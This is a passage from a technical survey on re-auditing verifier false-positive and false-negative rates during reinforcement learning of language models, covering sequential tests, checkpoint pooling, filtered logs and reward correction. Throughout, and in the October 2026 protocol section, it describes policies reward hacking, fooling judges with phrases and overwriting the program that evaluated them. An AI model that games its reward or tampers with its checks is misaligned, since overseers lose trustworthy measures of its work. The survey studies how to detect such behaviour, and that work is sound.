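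Disagreement also misses errors that both verifiers make. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) gave three small judging models factual claims without reference text. All three accepted the same 19.3% of the claims made false by changing a number. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened about a third as often. Checking only the claims on which the judges disagreed left every unanimous mistake in place. If training makes such shared mistakes more common, the disagreement rate might stay low while the true FPR rises.

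A team can decide when to audit again by grading answers to held-out prompts with both the training verifier and a better reference, and tracking the gap between the two scores. The size of the gap alone is a poor trigger. In Zhang's code experiments, the weaker tests inflated the training reward by more than 8 points but did little measurable harm to the policy. Yang and colleagues therefore look for a gap that widens because the reference score falls as the training score rises.

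A fall in the reference score can take several checks to confirm. On the science benchmark, the largest policy's reference score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600, which is about 1 point per check if checks are 20 steps apart. One or two lower scores could be chance. A change in the self-internalization gap takes just as long to confirm. Checks on held-out prompts can also miss a flaw that the policy exploits only on its training prompts.

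Wang and colleagues built an agent to look for exploitation in training logs, which cost about $0.05 per run. A simpler monitor read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged them without comparing steps. It cost about $0.003 but raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and giving it the rewards didn't help. Many exploitative habits look harmless in a single answer and become obvious only when early and late answers are compared.

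Comparing only the start and the end isn't enough to date the change. In a development run, an agent that looked almost exclusively at the first and last checkpoints placed the onset at step 631, while the reference onset was step 116. Wang and colleagues recommend checking a coarse set of checkpoints first, then looking closely at the stretch where the suspected behavior becomes more common. All six runs in their comparison contained exploitation, so it can't be used to estimate how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without any.

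Each of these signals can fail without anyone noticing, so a team that uses triggers still needs a maximum time between audits. A trigger can make the next audit happen sooner. The team can set the maximum with the doubling calculation, using the fastest growth it wants to guard against.

### The problem of repeated looks

Auditing often creates a statistical problem. Suppose a verifier's FPR never changes, and a team tests for an increase every 25 steps of a 500-step run. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the twenty tests use independent samples, the chance of at least one false alarm is

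1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the planned tests, giving each one 0.25%. If the team doesn't know how many audits there will be, it can give the i-th audit a share proportional to 1/i². The first audit then gets 3.0%, but the tenth gets only 0.03%, so detecting an increase late in the run takes much stronger evidence.

Another option is to confirm each alarm by testing a fresh sample. If both tests have a 5% false-alarm rate, an unchanged verifier triggers both only 0.25% of the time, so the chance of a confirmed false alarm in twenty audits is about 5%. This adds little labelling, because a stable verifier needs a second sample in only one audit in twenty on average. However, a real increase in the error rate must also trigger both tests, so the team may not confirm a small increase until a later audit.

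Reanalysing a growing pool of labels causes a similar problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated streams of yes-or-no results with a constant probability of yes. They recalculated an ordinary 90% lower bound as each sample grew to 1,000. At any one sample size, the bound was wrong in about 10% of streams, as intended. But the share of streams where it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

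### A test that is valid at any time

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a method that lets a team check after every label and stop at any time. One version works like a series of bets. Suppose the FPR was 0.05 at the first audit and the team wants an alarm if it exceeds 0.15. The null hypothesis is then that the FPR is at most m = 0.15.

The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Whenever a newly labelled answer turns out to be wrong, let x = 1 if the verifier accepted it and x = 0 if not. The team multiplies its stake by

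1 + λ(x − m)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the label. With λ = 1, an accepted wrong answer multiplies the stake by 1.85, and a rejected one multiplies it by 0.85. If the FPR is exactly 0.15, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the FPR is lower, the team loses money on average.

By Ville's inequality, a stake that starts at 1 and is placed only on fair or unfavourable bets has at most a δ probability of ever reaching 1/δ. The team can therefore raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20 and keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole run to at most 5%, however often it checks. Labels may arrive one at a time, in batches or after a delay.

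The stake reaches 20 after about 13 wrong answers if the FPR is 0.5 from the start of the test, and after about 94 if it is 0.25. When 80% of the policy's answers are correct, a team that labels one random answer per step finds a wrong one every five steps on average, so it would need about 65 steps to detect the increase to 0.5 and about 470 to detect the increase to 0.25.

Running the same test for every possible value of m gives a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that, with say 95% probability, all contain the true rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm when the lower bound for the new data exceeds an upper bound for the original rate by more than a set tolerance. The upper bound allows for sampling error in the first audit, and in one of their simulations with 1,000 labelled examples, this allowance was about 2.5 points. A team without such a large first audit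 can use an absolute limit instead, such as an FPR of 0.2.

### When the rate keeps changing

The confidence sequence from betting assumes a constant FPR. The FPR may change during training, so the sequence's lower bound is not a valid bound on the current FPR. The test's guarantee against false alarms still holds if the FPR varies, as long as it stays at or below m at every step, because each bet is then fair or unfavourable.

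However, a long period with a low FPR makes the test slower to detect a later rise. Suppose the FPR stays at 0.05 while the team labels 80 wrong answers, which shrinks the stake to about 0.00005. If the FPR then jumps to 0.5, the test needs about 57 more wrong answers to raise an alarm, compared with 13 if it had started at the jump.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different confidence sequence for changing rates, which covers the average rate since monitoring began. It makes no assumption about how the rate changes, but the average reacts slowly. If the FPR is 0.05 for 400 steps and then jumps to 0.5, the average doesn't pass an alarm threshold of 0.15 until step 515, so a valid alarm can't come before then, even with unlimited labels.

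*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the number of labels this method needs. At each time step, the monitor received one labelled example and 15 unlabelled ones. A second model predicted the missing labels, and the monitor used the true labels to correct for that model's average error. A poor predictor therefore made the estimate noisier but not biased.

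In a test on question answering, harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor, which also used unlabelled data, raised its alarm at about step 500, and a version that used only the true labels did so at about step 530. Both were set to allow a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter setting would have been slower still. In a 500-step training run, the monitor's alarm would have come at the end.

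Restarting the test reduces the delay. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm as soon as any test does. A test that began near the change has little data from before the change to outweigh. The guarantee is weaker, however, because a procedure that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the expected time to the first false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, so setting δ to 0.001 guarantees an expected time of at least 1,000 steps. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), Shekhar and Ramdas show that a related method has a shorter expected delay when the increase in errors is larger.

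These methods control false alarms but do not guarantee that a team will catch an increase in time. With the doubling behaviour, a person reading the labelled answers may well notice a strange new one before any test on the error rate detects the increase.

### How large a repeat audit has to be

Zhou and Lin tested repeat audits of different sizes. They first calibrated their panel of three judges on false claims that contradicted themselves. A majority of the panel accepted only 1.3% of these claims, and the diagnostic gave no warning in any of ten random splits of the data. They then replaced some of these claims with harder false ones and ran a new audit with 25, 50 or 95 labelled false claims. The table shows how many of the ten splits each audit flagged.

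| New false claims | Share replaced | Panel's FPR | 25 labels | 50 labels | 95 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers | 10% | 5.4% | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Changed numbers | 100% | 42.9% | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Changed names | 10% | 2.1% | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Changed names | 100% | 11.1% | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Scientific claims | 10% | 3.3% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Scientific claims | 100% | 19.8% | 4 | 6 | 10 |

An audit with 95 false claims flagged every complete replacement but often missed a partial one. An audit with 25 false claims did not reliably detect even a rise in the false positive rate (FPR) from 1.3% to 11.1%.

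Part of the reason is that the diagnostic gives a warning only if the judges' errors also coincide more often than chance would explain. Counting wrong acceptances would have been more sensitive to a higher FPR. Among 25 false claims, an FPR of 1.3% produces two or more acceptances about 4% of the time, while an FPR of 11.1% does so about 78% of the time. The experiment also changed the claims abruptly and involved no training, so it doesn't show how quickly a policy would make an old calibration obsolete.

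### Practice at AI developers

Developers that trained on human preferences were already collecting new labels regularly in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes updating reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human comparisons. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) also describes weekly batches of human labels. Meta collected comparisons of answers from its latest models because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it has seen.

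These updates kept the verifier current, but a team that retrains a reward model on new labels right away may never find out how inaccurate the old one had become. Testing the old model on the new labels before retraining would serve as an audit and need no extra labelling. A weekly schedule also fixes the number of days between updates, while error drift depends on how much training happens in those days.

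Two technical reports from 2025 describe other precautions. In the version of *DeepSeek-R1* published in *Nature*, the team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement learning stage, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* describes a judging model that the team kept updating during training, using the policy's current answers to tasks with checkable results. Limiting the number of steps gives the policy less time to exploit the rewards, and updating the judge can correct some errors as they arise, but neither precaution measures the error rates that remain.

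Both published schedules with checks every 20 or 25 steps came from researchers at Scale AI in 2026. Scale AI supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. The researchers ran the checks to study reward hacking, so the schedules are not evidence of what developers do in their largest training runs.

### The October 2026 reporting protocol

Gupta and Joshi proposed a reporting protocol in October 2026 to make RLVR studies easier to compare. They ask researchers to report the FPR and FNR, or TPR − FPR with a confidence interval, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. They also ask for a trusted reward alongside the training reward, results for both the best and the final checkpoint, and tests of judging models with deceptive answers.

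Auditing again at the end of training would be clearly better than a single audit beforehand, because it would show whether the rates had changed. But two audits can't show when they changed, and they can miss a temporary problem, such as the dip in correct rewards around step 200 in He and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle run. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which policies could overwrite the program that evaluated them. The policies' early attempts failed and they went back to solving the tasks, but they later succeeded in cheating. In such a run, the final audit would find the cheating only after the policy had learned it.

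## Which checkpoints to sample and how to combine them

A team auditing a verifier has to choose which answers to label. It can use answers the policy wrote during training, draw new ones from the latest checkpoint, or use stored answers from earlier checkpoints. Published work offers little guidance, because almost every verifier error rate that Gupta and Joshi found in the literature was measured on a fixed set of answers rather than on answers from a policy during training.

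### Sources of answers

Answers from training require no extra sampling, and they are the ones that earned the rewards. There are also many of them, which is how Zhang's training runs exposed leaky tests that an audit of 16 programs per task had missed. But they can give a misleading picture of the verifier.

One reason is that many runs reuse prompts, and training may already have raised the FPR on them. In the earlier calculation for a single prompt, the FPR rose from 1% to 6.9% at 1/β = 2. If none of that learning carried over to other prompts, an audit on training prompts would find 6.9%, which is the FPR that applies to the rewards given during the run, and an audit on new prompts would find 1%. Egashira and colleagues avoided the problem by never repeating a prompt.

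Fresh samples from the latest checkpoint let the team choose the prompts, but the sampling settings may differ from those used in training. Zhang trained at a temperature of 1.0 and tested checkpoints at 0.8, which makes unlikely tokens rarer. *DAPO* (2025) used a stronger restriction in its tests, letting the model choose at each position only from the most likely tokens that together made up 70% of the probability. If a policy opens 75% of its answers with an ordinary word and 25% with a phrase that fools the judge, it would never open with the phrase under this restriction. An audit of the training reward should therefore use the training settings.

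Training answers can also be slightly out of date. *DAPO* updated the policy 16 times on each batch of answers, so the resulting policy was 16 updates newer than the one that wrote them. In asynchronous training, the policy changes while other machines are generating answers. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) describes saving surplus answers from one batch for the next, which mixes answers from two versions of the policy. The resulting error is usually small. If the odds of an exploit double every 20 steps, an estimate from answers four steps old will be 13% too low. Recording which version of the policy wrote each answer is enough to correct the dates.

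Stored answers are most useful for finding when a change began. Text takes up little space, so a team can save a few hundred random answers from every checkpoint and label them only if a later audit finds a problem. Labels on old answers measure the verifier's error rates under the old policy, unless the team reweights them.

### Logs written after filtering

A training log may also omit the answers that matter most. *DAPO* discards groups whose answers all receive the same verdict, because they contribute nothing to training, and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of groups with mixed verdicts. This filter is widely available, and NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* documents it as an ordinary setting in the company's training software.

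A log written after this filter leaves out every prompt on which the verifier accepted all the answers, including any prompts where the policy has learned to get all its answers wrongly accepted.

The table gives a made-up example with 1,000 prompts and eight answers to each. In the groups with mixed verdicts, 2,000 answers are correct and accepted, 1,900 are wrong and rejected, and 100 are wrong but accepted.

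| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with mixed verdicts (kept) | 500 | 500 |
| All correct and accepted (discarded) | 100 | 300 |
| All wrong and rejected (discarded) | 400 | 100 |
| All wrong but accepted (discarded) | 0 | 100 |
| True FPR | 1.9% | 25% |
| FPR in the filtered log | 5% | 5% |
| True precision | 97% | 83% |
| Precision in the filtered log | 95% | 95% |

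The true FPR rises thirteenfold, but the FPR computed from the filtered log stays the same. Early on, the filter mainly removes wrong answers that the verifier rejected, so the computed FPR is too high. Later it removes many that the verifier accepted, so the computed FPR is too low.

Real runs probably shift in the same direction. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems from a small Qwen model that had not yet trained on them. Most of the rule checkers tested gave all eight answers the same verdict in about 65% of the groups. These checkers accepted only 26% of all answers, so most of those groups must have been rejected entirely. *DAPO* found that the share of prompts with every answer accepted kept rising during training. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes the filter for concentrating training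 on problems of medium difficulty, and an audit of the filtered log concentrates on the same problems.

An audit of a filtered log misses more false positives when the policy exploits the flaw more completely. Zhang's runs included tasks on which every passing program in the initial audit had failed the extra tests. Even on those tasks, 76.8% of the groups had mixed verdicts, so a filtered log would still have contained many of the false positives. In the arithmetic experiments, however, the verifier with the near-miss flaw soon accepted almost everything. If it accepts each answer independently with 98% probability, 92% of groups of four contain only accepted answers, and the filter would remove them.

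A team can fix this by writing the log before filtering. *DAPO* runs the verifier before it filters, so the full set of verdicts is available to log. If storage is limited, the team can record how many groups were all accepted, all rejected and mixed, and save a few random answers from each kind of group. It can then label some of the saved answers from each kind and weight the results by how common that kind was.

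### Spreading labels over prompts

Labelling a whole group of answers to one prompt is convenient but inefficient, because the verifier tends to make the same mistake on all of them. Xin estimated a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors within a group. For k answers with correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent answers is

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With k = 8, this gives 8/4.71 = 1.7, so 100 labels on complete groups are worth about 21 independent labels, while 100 labels on 100 different prompts are worth 100.

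The correlation varied with the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with units and about 0.69 for square roots. Some of the correlation may come from difficult prompts, where any answer is more likely to cause a verifier error, but the advice to label one answer per prompt still holds.

### Pooling neighbouring checkpoints

A single audit often has too few labels to estimate the error rate precisely. Adding labels from earlier checkpoints reduces sampling error but makes the estimate lag if the rate is changing.

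Suppose the last W checkpoints have n independent labels each. The rate is r at the latest checkpoint and has been changing by b per checkpoint, so it was r − b at the previous one, r − 2b at the one before, and so on. The average of these W rates differs from r by b(W − 1)/2. The sampling variance of an average of nW labels is about r(1 − r)/(nW). Adding the square of the lag gives

squared error ≈ r(1 − r)/(nW) + [b(W − 1)/2]²

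The table gives the square root of this error, in percentage points, for r = 0.1 and n = 50.

| Change per checkpoint (b) | W = 1 | W = 2 | W = 3 | W = 4 | W = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.24 | 3.04 | 2.65 | **2.60** | 2.76 |
| 0.05 | 4.24 | **3.91** | 5.57 | 7.79 | 10.18 |
| 0.1 | **4.24** | 5.83 | 10.30 | 15.15 | 20.09 |

It is best to pool four checkpoints when drift is slow, pool two when it is moderate, and use only the latest when it is fast. Pooling too many checkpoints increases the error far more than pooling too few. With b = 0.1, using four checkpoints more than triples the error, whereas with b = 0.01, using only the latest one raises it by about 60%.

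The team doesn't know b. Pooling two checkpoints beats using the latest alone only if b is below √(2r(1 − r)/n), which is 6 points here. That threshold equals the standard error of the difference between the two checkpoints' estimates, so the team can't reliably tell from the two audits alone whether to pool them.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024) choose the window from the data in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*. Their method compares the average over a long window with the averages over shorter ones and counts a difference as drift only if it exceeds an allowance for sampling noise. The method does not require knowing how fast the rate changes, and they prove that its error is close to that of the best window, up to a logarithmic factor. For steady drift, the best window length is proportional to b^(−2/3), where b is the drift rate, so if drift is eight times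 slower, the best window is about four times longer.

However, the proof requires wide margins. With 50 labels from each of six checkpoints, an error rate near 0.1 and a 90% guarantee, the method would detect drift only if the latest checkpoint's rate differed from the average of all six by about 58 percentage points. A team with so few labels would do better to choose a short window in advance, based on the fastest drift it wants to allow for.

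*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses wavelets instead of a fixed window, and these can follow a trend as well as a constant level. The simplest way to follow a trend is to fit a straight line. Fitting one to four checkpoints removes the lag under steady drift, but the estimate for the latest checkpoint has a standard error of 3.5 points. For b = 0.01, plain pooling is more accurate.

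To combine FPRs across checkpoints, the team should pool the counts instead of averaging the rates. Suppose the verifier accepted 2 of 20 wrong answers at one checkpoint and 2 of 5 at the next. The average of the two rates is 25%, but it weights the 5 answers as heavily as the 20. The pooled counts give 4/25, or 16%.

### Exponentially decaying weights

A window gives a checkpoint full weight until it drops out entirely. A smoother method multiplies a checkpoint's weight by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, each time a new one arrives:

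new estimate = (1 − λ) · latest rate + λ · previous estimate

After many checkpoints, the average lag is λ/(1 − λ) checkpoints, and the variance is the same as for an average of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) equally weighted checkpoints. Setting λ = (W − 1)/(W + 1) gives the same lag and variance as a window of length W, so the squared-error formula still applies. For W = 4, λ is 0.6, and the latest checkpoint gets 40% of the weight, the one before it 24%, and the one before that 14%.

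A window recovers completely from a sudden change once it no longer includes checkpoints from before the change. With exponential weights and λ = 0.6, those checkpoints still have 13% of the weight after four new ones. Exponential weights therefore suit gradual drift better than sudden failures, such as the one in Huang and colleagues' mathematics run.

### Judging the same prompts again

If the team mainly wants to know whether the error rate has changed, it can label answers to the same prompts at successive checkpoints. Each sample then contains the same hard prompts, so chance differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Mahmoud and colleagues reused their test prompts this way.

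Suppose the share of answers that are wrong but accepted rises from 10% to 15%, and each audit labels one answer to each of 200 prompts. With different prompts each time, the difference has a standard error of 3.3 points, so an increase of 5 points could easily be chance. Now suppose the prompts are the same, and 7% of them change from having no false positive to having one while 2% change the other way. The standard error falls to

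√[(0.07 + 0.02 − 0.05²)/200] = 0.021

The increase is now 2.4 standard errors. Getting the same precision with different prompts would take about 2.5 times as many labels.

The FPR is harder to compare this way, because the policy gets different prompts wrong at each checkpoint. A team can separately compare the FPR on prompts that the policy got wrong at both checkpoints. If the verifier accepts a larger share of the wrong answers to these prompts at the later checkpoint, the rise can't come merely from the policy having solved the easy prompts.

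Labelling the same prompts at every checkpoint is less useful for pooling. If errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints, labelling 50 prompts at four checkpoints gives as much information as 80 independent labels, whereas using new prompts each time gives 200. A team that wants to measure both the error rate and its change can keep some prompts fixed and replace the rest.

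### Labelling newly accepted answers

Another way to find a change early is to label prompts where the verifier accepts the policy's current answer but rejected its answer at the previous checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues based their exploitation rate on this idea, applied to rubric criteria, because newly credited criteria reflect what the policy is currently learning and exclude many errors that were there from the start.

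The result is the error rate of new credit, which can be very different from the error rate of all accepted answers. Suppose the verifier now accepts answers to 150 of 200 prompts. For 110 of these prompts, it also accepted the previous answer, and 100 of the current answers are correct. For the other 40, the acceptance is new, and only 20 answers are correct. The error rate is therefore 50% (20/40) for new credit, but 20% (30/150) for all accepted answers.

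To estimate overall precision, the team needs to label some of the 110 continuing cases as well as the 40 new ones, and weight each group's precision by its size. Earlier labels for the continuing cases aren't enough, because the policy may have since replaced a correct answer with a wrong one that the verifier also accepts. Labelling only the new cases would miss that change.

Random sampling also makes some answers look newly accepted when nothing has changed. If the verifier accepts half of the policy's answers to a prompt at both checkpoints, comparing one answer from each will show a rejection followed by an acceptance a quarter of the time. Sampling several answers per prompt and comparing acceptance rates makes real changes easier to find.

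### Previewing the next policy

An audit measures the verifier's error rates on the current policy, which further training will change. To get an idea of the error rates later in training, a team can sample N answers to each prompt from the current checkpoint and keep the one the verifier scores highest. This method, best-of-N sampling, favours the same answers as training does but leaves the policy unchanged.

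With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the team picks at random among the accepted answers. If the verifier accepts a share a of the answers to a prompt, the chance that the selected answer is an accepted one is

1 − (1 − a)^N

As in the calculation for KL-penalized training, precision on that prompt stays the same, but pooled precision can fall. In the earlier example with one easy and one hard prompt, training lowered pooled precision from 0.975 to 0.69. Best-of-16 sampling from the starting policy gives 0.84, and best-of-64 gives 0.70.

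*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides the main experimental evidence. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, then judged them without seeing any tests or reference solutions. With one random program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the pass rate on hidden unit tests. With the program the judge rated highest of the 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap was 37.8 points when a larger Qwen model judged the same programs, so a preview is also a way to compare candidate verifiers before training.

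Zhou found a similar pattern when training a policy on its own judgements. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, and training rewarded the answers it judged correct. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, and its false positive rate (FPR) rose from 65% to 91%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhang cites the best-of-N result as evidence that training selected existing errors.

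These experiments don't establish that a preview predicts a particular training run. The best-of-N tests used programming and competition mathematics, while the self-play training used grade-school mathematics, so Zhou never compared a preview with later training on the same task. When Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma model and five random seeds, the judge's acceptance rate rose significantly in three runs but not in the other two. All five runs started from the same model, so a preview of that model could not have predicted which runs would show the increase.

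A preview is also unlikely to reveal an exploit that the policy hardly ever writes. Best-of-N sampling makes an answer at most N times as likely, so if a policy submits a single brace once in a million answers, best-of-16 sampling raises that to at most 16 in a million. It also can't spread a habit from one prompt to another, as training can. A preview that shows no exploits is therefore weak evidence that none will appear during training.

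With an accept-or-reject verifier, previews are most informative on prompts with a low pass rate. If the verifier already accepts most ordinary answers to a prompt, choosing among the accepted ones changes little.

### An illustration with 600 labels

The following allocation illustrates a 500-step run with an audit of 100 labels at the start and after every 100 steps. No study has tested this allocation.

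| Step | Random accepted answers | Random rejected answers | Newly accepted answers | Best-of-16 preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 100, 200, 300 and 400 (each) | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 500 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 280 | 120 | 100 | 100 |

The random answers come from the unfiltered training log, with one answer per prompt. The newly accepted answers come from a fixed set of held-out prompts, on which the team runs the policy and verifier at every audit. The previews use other held-out prompts with low pass rates. Step 0 has no earlier checkpoint to compare with, so its labels for newly accepted answers go to random accepted answers instead. Step 500 has no further training to preview, so its preview labels also go to random accepted answers.

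The team estimates the verifier's current error rates from the random answers only. It multiplies the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones by the pass rate, and the share among the rejected ones by one minus the pass rate. The FPR is the first product divided by the sum of the two. The other 40 labels can reveal a new kind of mistake, but including them in the same count would overstate the error rates.

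Suppose 80% of answers are correct, the verifier's recall is 90% and its FPR has risen to 50%. If we label a random sample of 40 accepted and 20 rejected answers, the standard error is about 12 percentage points for the FPR, 5 for precision and 2 for recall. An audit of this size can distinguish an FPR of 50% from one of 5%, but not 15% from 5%. In this example, the best way to split the 60 labels is 45 accepted and 15 rejected answers for estimating the FPR, or 15 accepted and 45 rejected for estimating recall.

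## What to do when the measured error rates have changed

When an audit shows that a verifier's error rates have changed, the team can correct the rewards and continue, repair or replace the verifier, return to an earlier checkpoint, or stop. The right choice depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors.

| What the audit finds | Response that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
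| Higher FPR, but the reference score is still rising | Continue and audit again soon | The errors may do little harm, as in Zhang's code runs |
| More errors that look random, with TPR well above FPR | Continue, perhaps with corrected rewards | The policy can't learn to trigger them |
| Correct answers rejected because of their form | Recheck rejected answers | A second check can recover the lost rewards |
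| One kind of wrong answer is accepted and spreading | Repair the verifier | Corrected rewards would still favour these answers |
| Nearly all answers exploit a flaw | Repair, then return to an earlier checkpoint | The policy writes too few other answers to learn from |
| TPR no higher than FPR, or no affordable repair | Stop and keep the best earlier checkpoint | Further training is useless or harmful |

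The evidence for most of these remedies is narrow. Gupta and Joshi found none that had been shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. The evidence for each defence against exploitable false positives came from a single policy, judge or task.

### Correcting the reward

If errors are random and the team knows their rates, it can adjust each reward so that it is right on average. Let r̃ be the verifier's reward, 1 or 0. Its average is 1 − FNR for correct answers and FPR for incorrect ones. The corrected reward is

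r̂ = (r̃ − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

It averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. The denominator is J, the difference between TPR and FPR.

The correction does harm if the rates are out of date. Suppose a team assumes an FPR of 0.05 and an FNR of 0.10, but the FPR has risen to 0.5. Incorrect answers then receive an average reward of (0.5 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.53 instead of 0.

| True FPR | FPR in the formula | Accepted answer earns | Rejected answer earns | Average, correct answers | Average, wrong answers |
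|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.12 | −0.06 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.12 | −0.06 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 1 | 0 |

Updating the formula, as in the last row, restores the averages but may not solve the problem. Suppose the FPR rose because the verifier accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain keyword. Each of these answers now earns 1.25, while correct answers earn only 1 on average because the verifier rejects a tenth of them. The policy still gains by using the keyword. No formula based only on the verdict can prevent this, because any such formula gives accepted wrong answers the same reward as accepted correct ones.

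In GRPO, correcting the raw rewards also has no effect. The correction shifts and scales all rewards in a group equally, and GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which restores the original advantages. Published methods therefore apply the correction after this normalization.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) show in *Noise-corrected GRPO* why a correction can help even when random errors leave the direction of learning unchanged. The errors shrink the learning signal but not the KL penalty, so training settles at a lower accuracy. They estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled data, and correcting for these errors raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. In some tests with artificial noise, a small Llama model did better with noise and correction than with clean rewards, so part of the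 gain may come from something other than correcting the errors.

### Re-estimating the false-negative rate during training

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the FNR throughout training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule checker rejects. The rule checker might have rejected the correct answer 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3.

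A "forward" correction needs only an estimate of the FNR. It reweights the updates so that their average direction matches training on correct rewards. For example, accepted answers can get a weight of FNR and rejected ones a weight of FNR − 1. The weights then average zero for correct answers and −J for incorrect ones, where J = 1 − FNR − FPR. A higher FPR weakens the push against wrong answers but doesn't reverse it as long as J is positive.

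Gupta and Joshi report that the method scored 31.2 with injected false negatives that depended on an answer's format, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, the gain over the rule checker's rewards was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Leaving injected errors uncorrected also damaged other abilities. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 73.9 to 43.9 on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions.

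Rechecking only rejections can't reveal a rising FPR, and false positives also distort the FNR estimate. Suppose the rule accepts 300 of 1,000 answers, and the small model rechecks 70 of the 700 rejections and finds 7 correct. That implies the rule rejected about 70 correct answers in total. If all 300 accepted answers are correct, the FNR is 70/370, or 19%. If 100 of them are wrong, the recheck gives the same result, but the FNR is 70/270, or 26%. A team that assumed every accepted answer was correct would therefore underestimate the FNR. Rechecking some accepted answers as well would fix both problems.

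The small model's errors can also distort the FNR estimate. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one LLM verifier in this work had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%. If the model rechecking the 70 rejections had these error rates, it would overturn about 27 of them instead of 7, and the estimated FNR would be 47%. A team should therefore compare the small model's judgments with human labels before using its estimates.

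### Wrong labels that follow the model's own errors

Even knowing the true error rates may not be enough. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose answer keys contained wrong answers written by the model. An earlier study had used the same data and found that such errors did little harm to training. Zhu and Kang checked the supposedly wrong answers with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a GPT-5 judge and manual inspection, and removed 16.4% of the data, mostly because the answers were correct.

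When half of the problems had wrong answer keys, the forward correction did no better overall than ordinary GRPO, even though it was given the true noise rates. All five algorithms tested as alternatives to GRPO ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys.

The correction fails because the verifier's errors depend on the question. Suppose that on every problem, 20% of the policy's answers are correct, 40% give the same wrong result, and 40% are wrong in other ways. If the answer key contains that common wrong result, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J is −0.5. If the key is right, J is 1. When half the problems have a wrong key, the overall TPR is 0.5 and the FPR is 0.25, so J is 0.25. Dividing all rewards by 0.25 makes every update four times as large, including those that reinforce the wrong result.

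These labels are also easy for the policy to match. When all the labels were wrong, its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. A rising reward would have been especially misleading here.

Zhu and Kang also found that fixing the labels worked and adjusting the rewards did not, this time with human errors. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on the corrected examples.

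### Repairing or replacing the verifier

If the audit found false negatives, the simplest repair is to let a second verifier overturn rejections. Gupta and Joshi describe one such system, TinyV, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Nobody has reported its false-positive rate, so a team using it would have to audit the answers it accepts. A more accurate verifier also doesn't guarantee a much better policy. Another model, xVerify, was far more accurate than a common rule checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

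Repairs to test suites can replace one error with another. In one audit of coding environments, 61.9% of the new tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution. Running each new test on a known correct program would catch such defects. A pipeline that tested its repairs by running them fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

A judging model can be trained on the tricks that fool it. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, this training cut the average number of false positives during a GRPO run from 655 to 42 across ten seeds and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time, and a policy that trains for long enough might find them too.

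### Adapting a reward model without new labels

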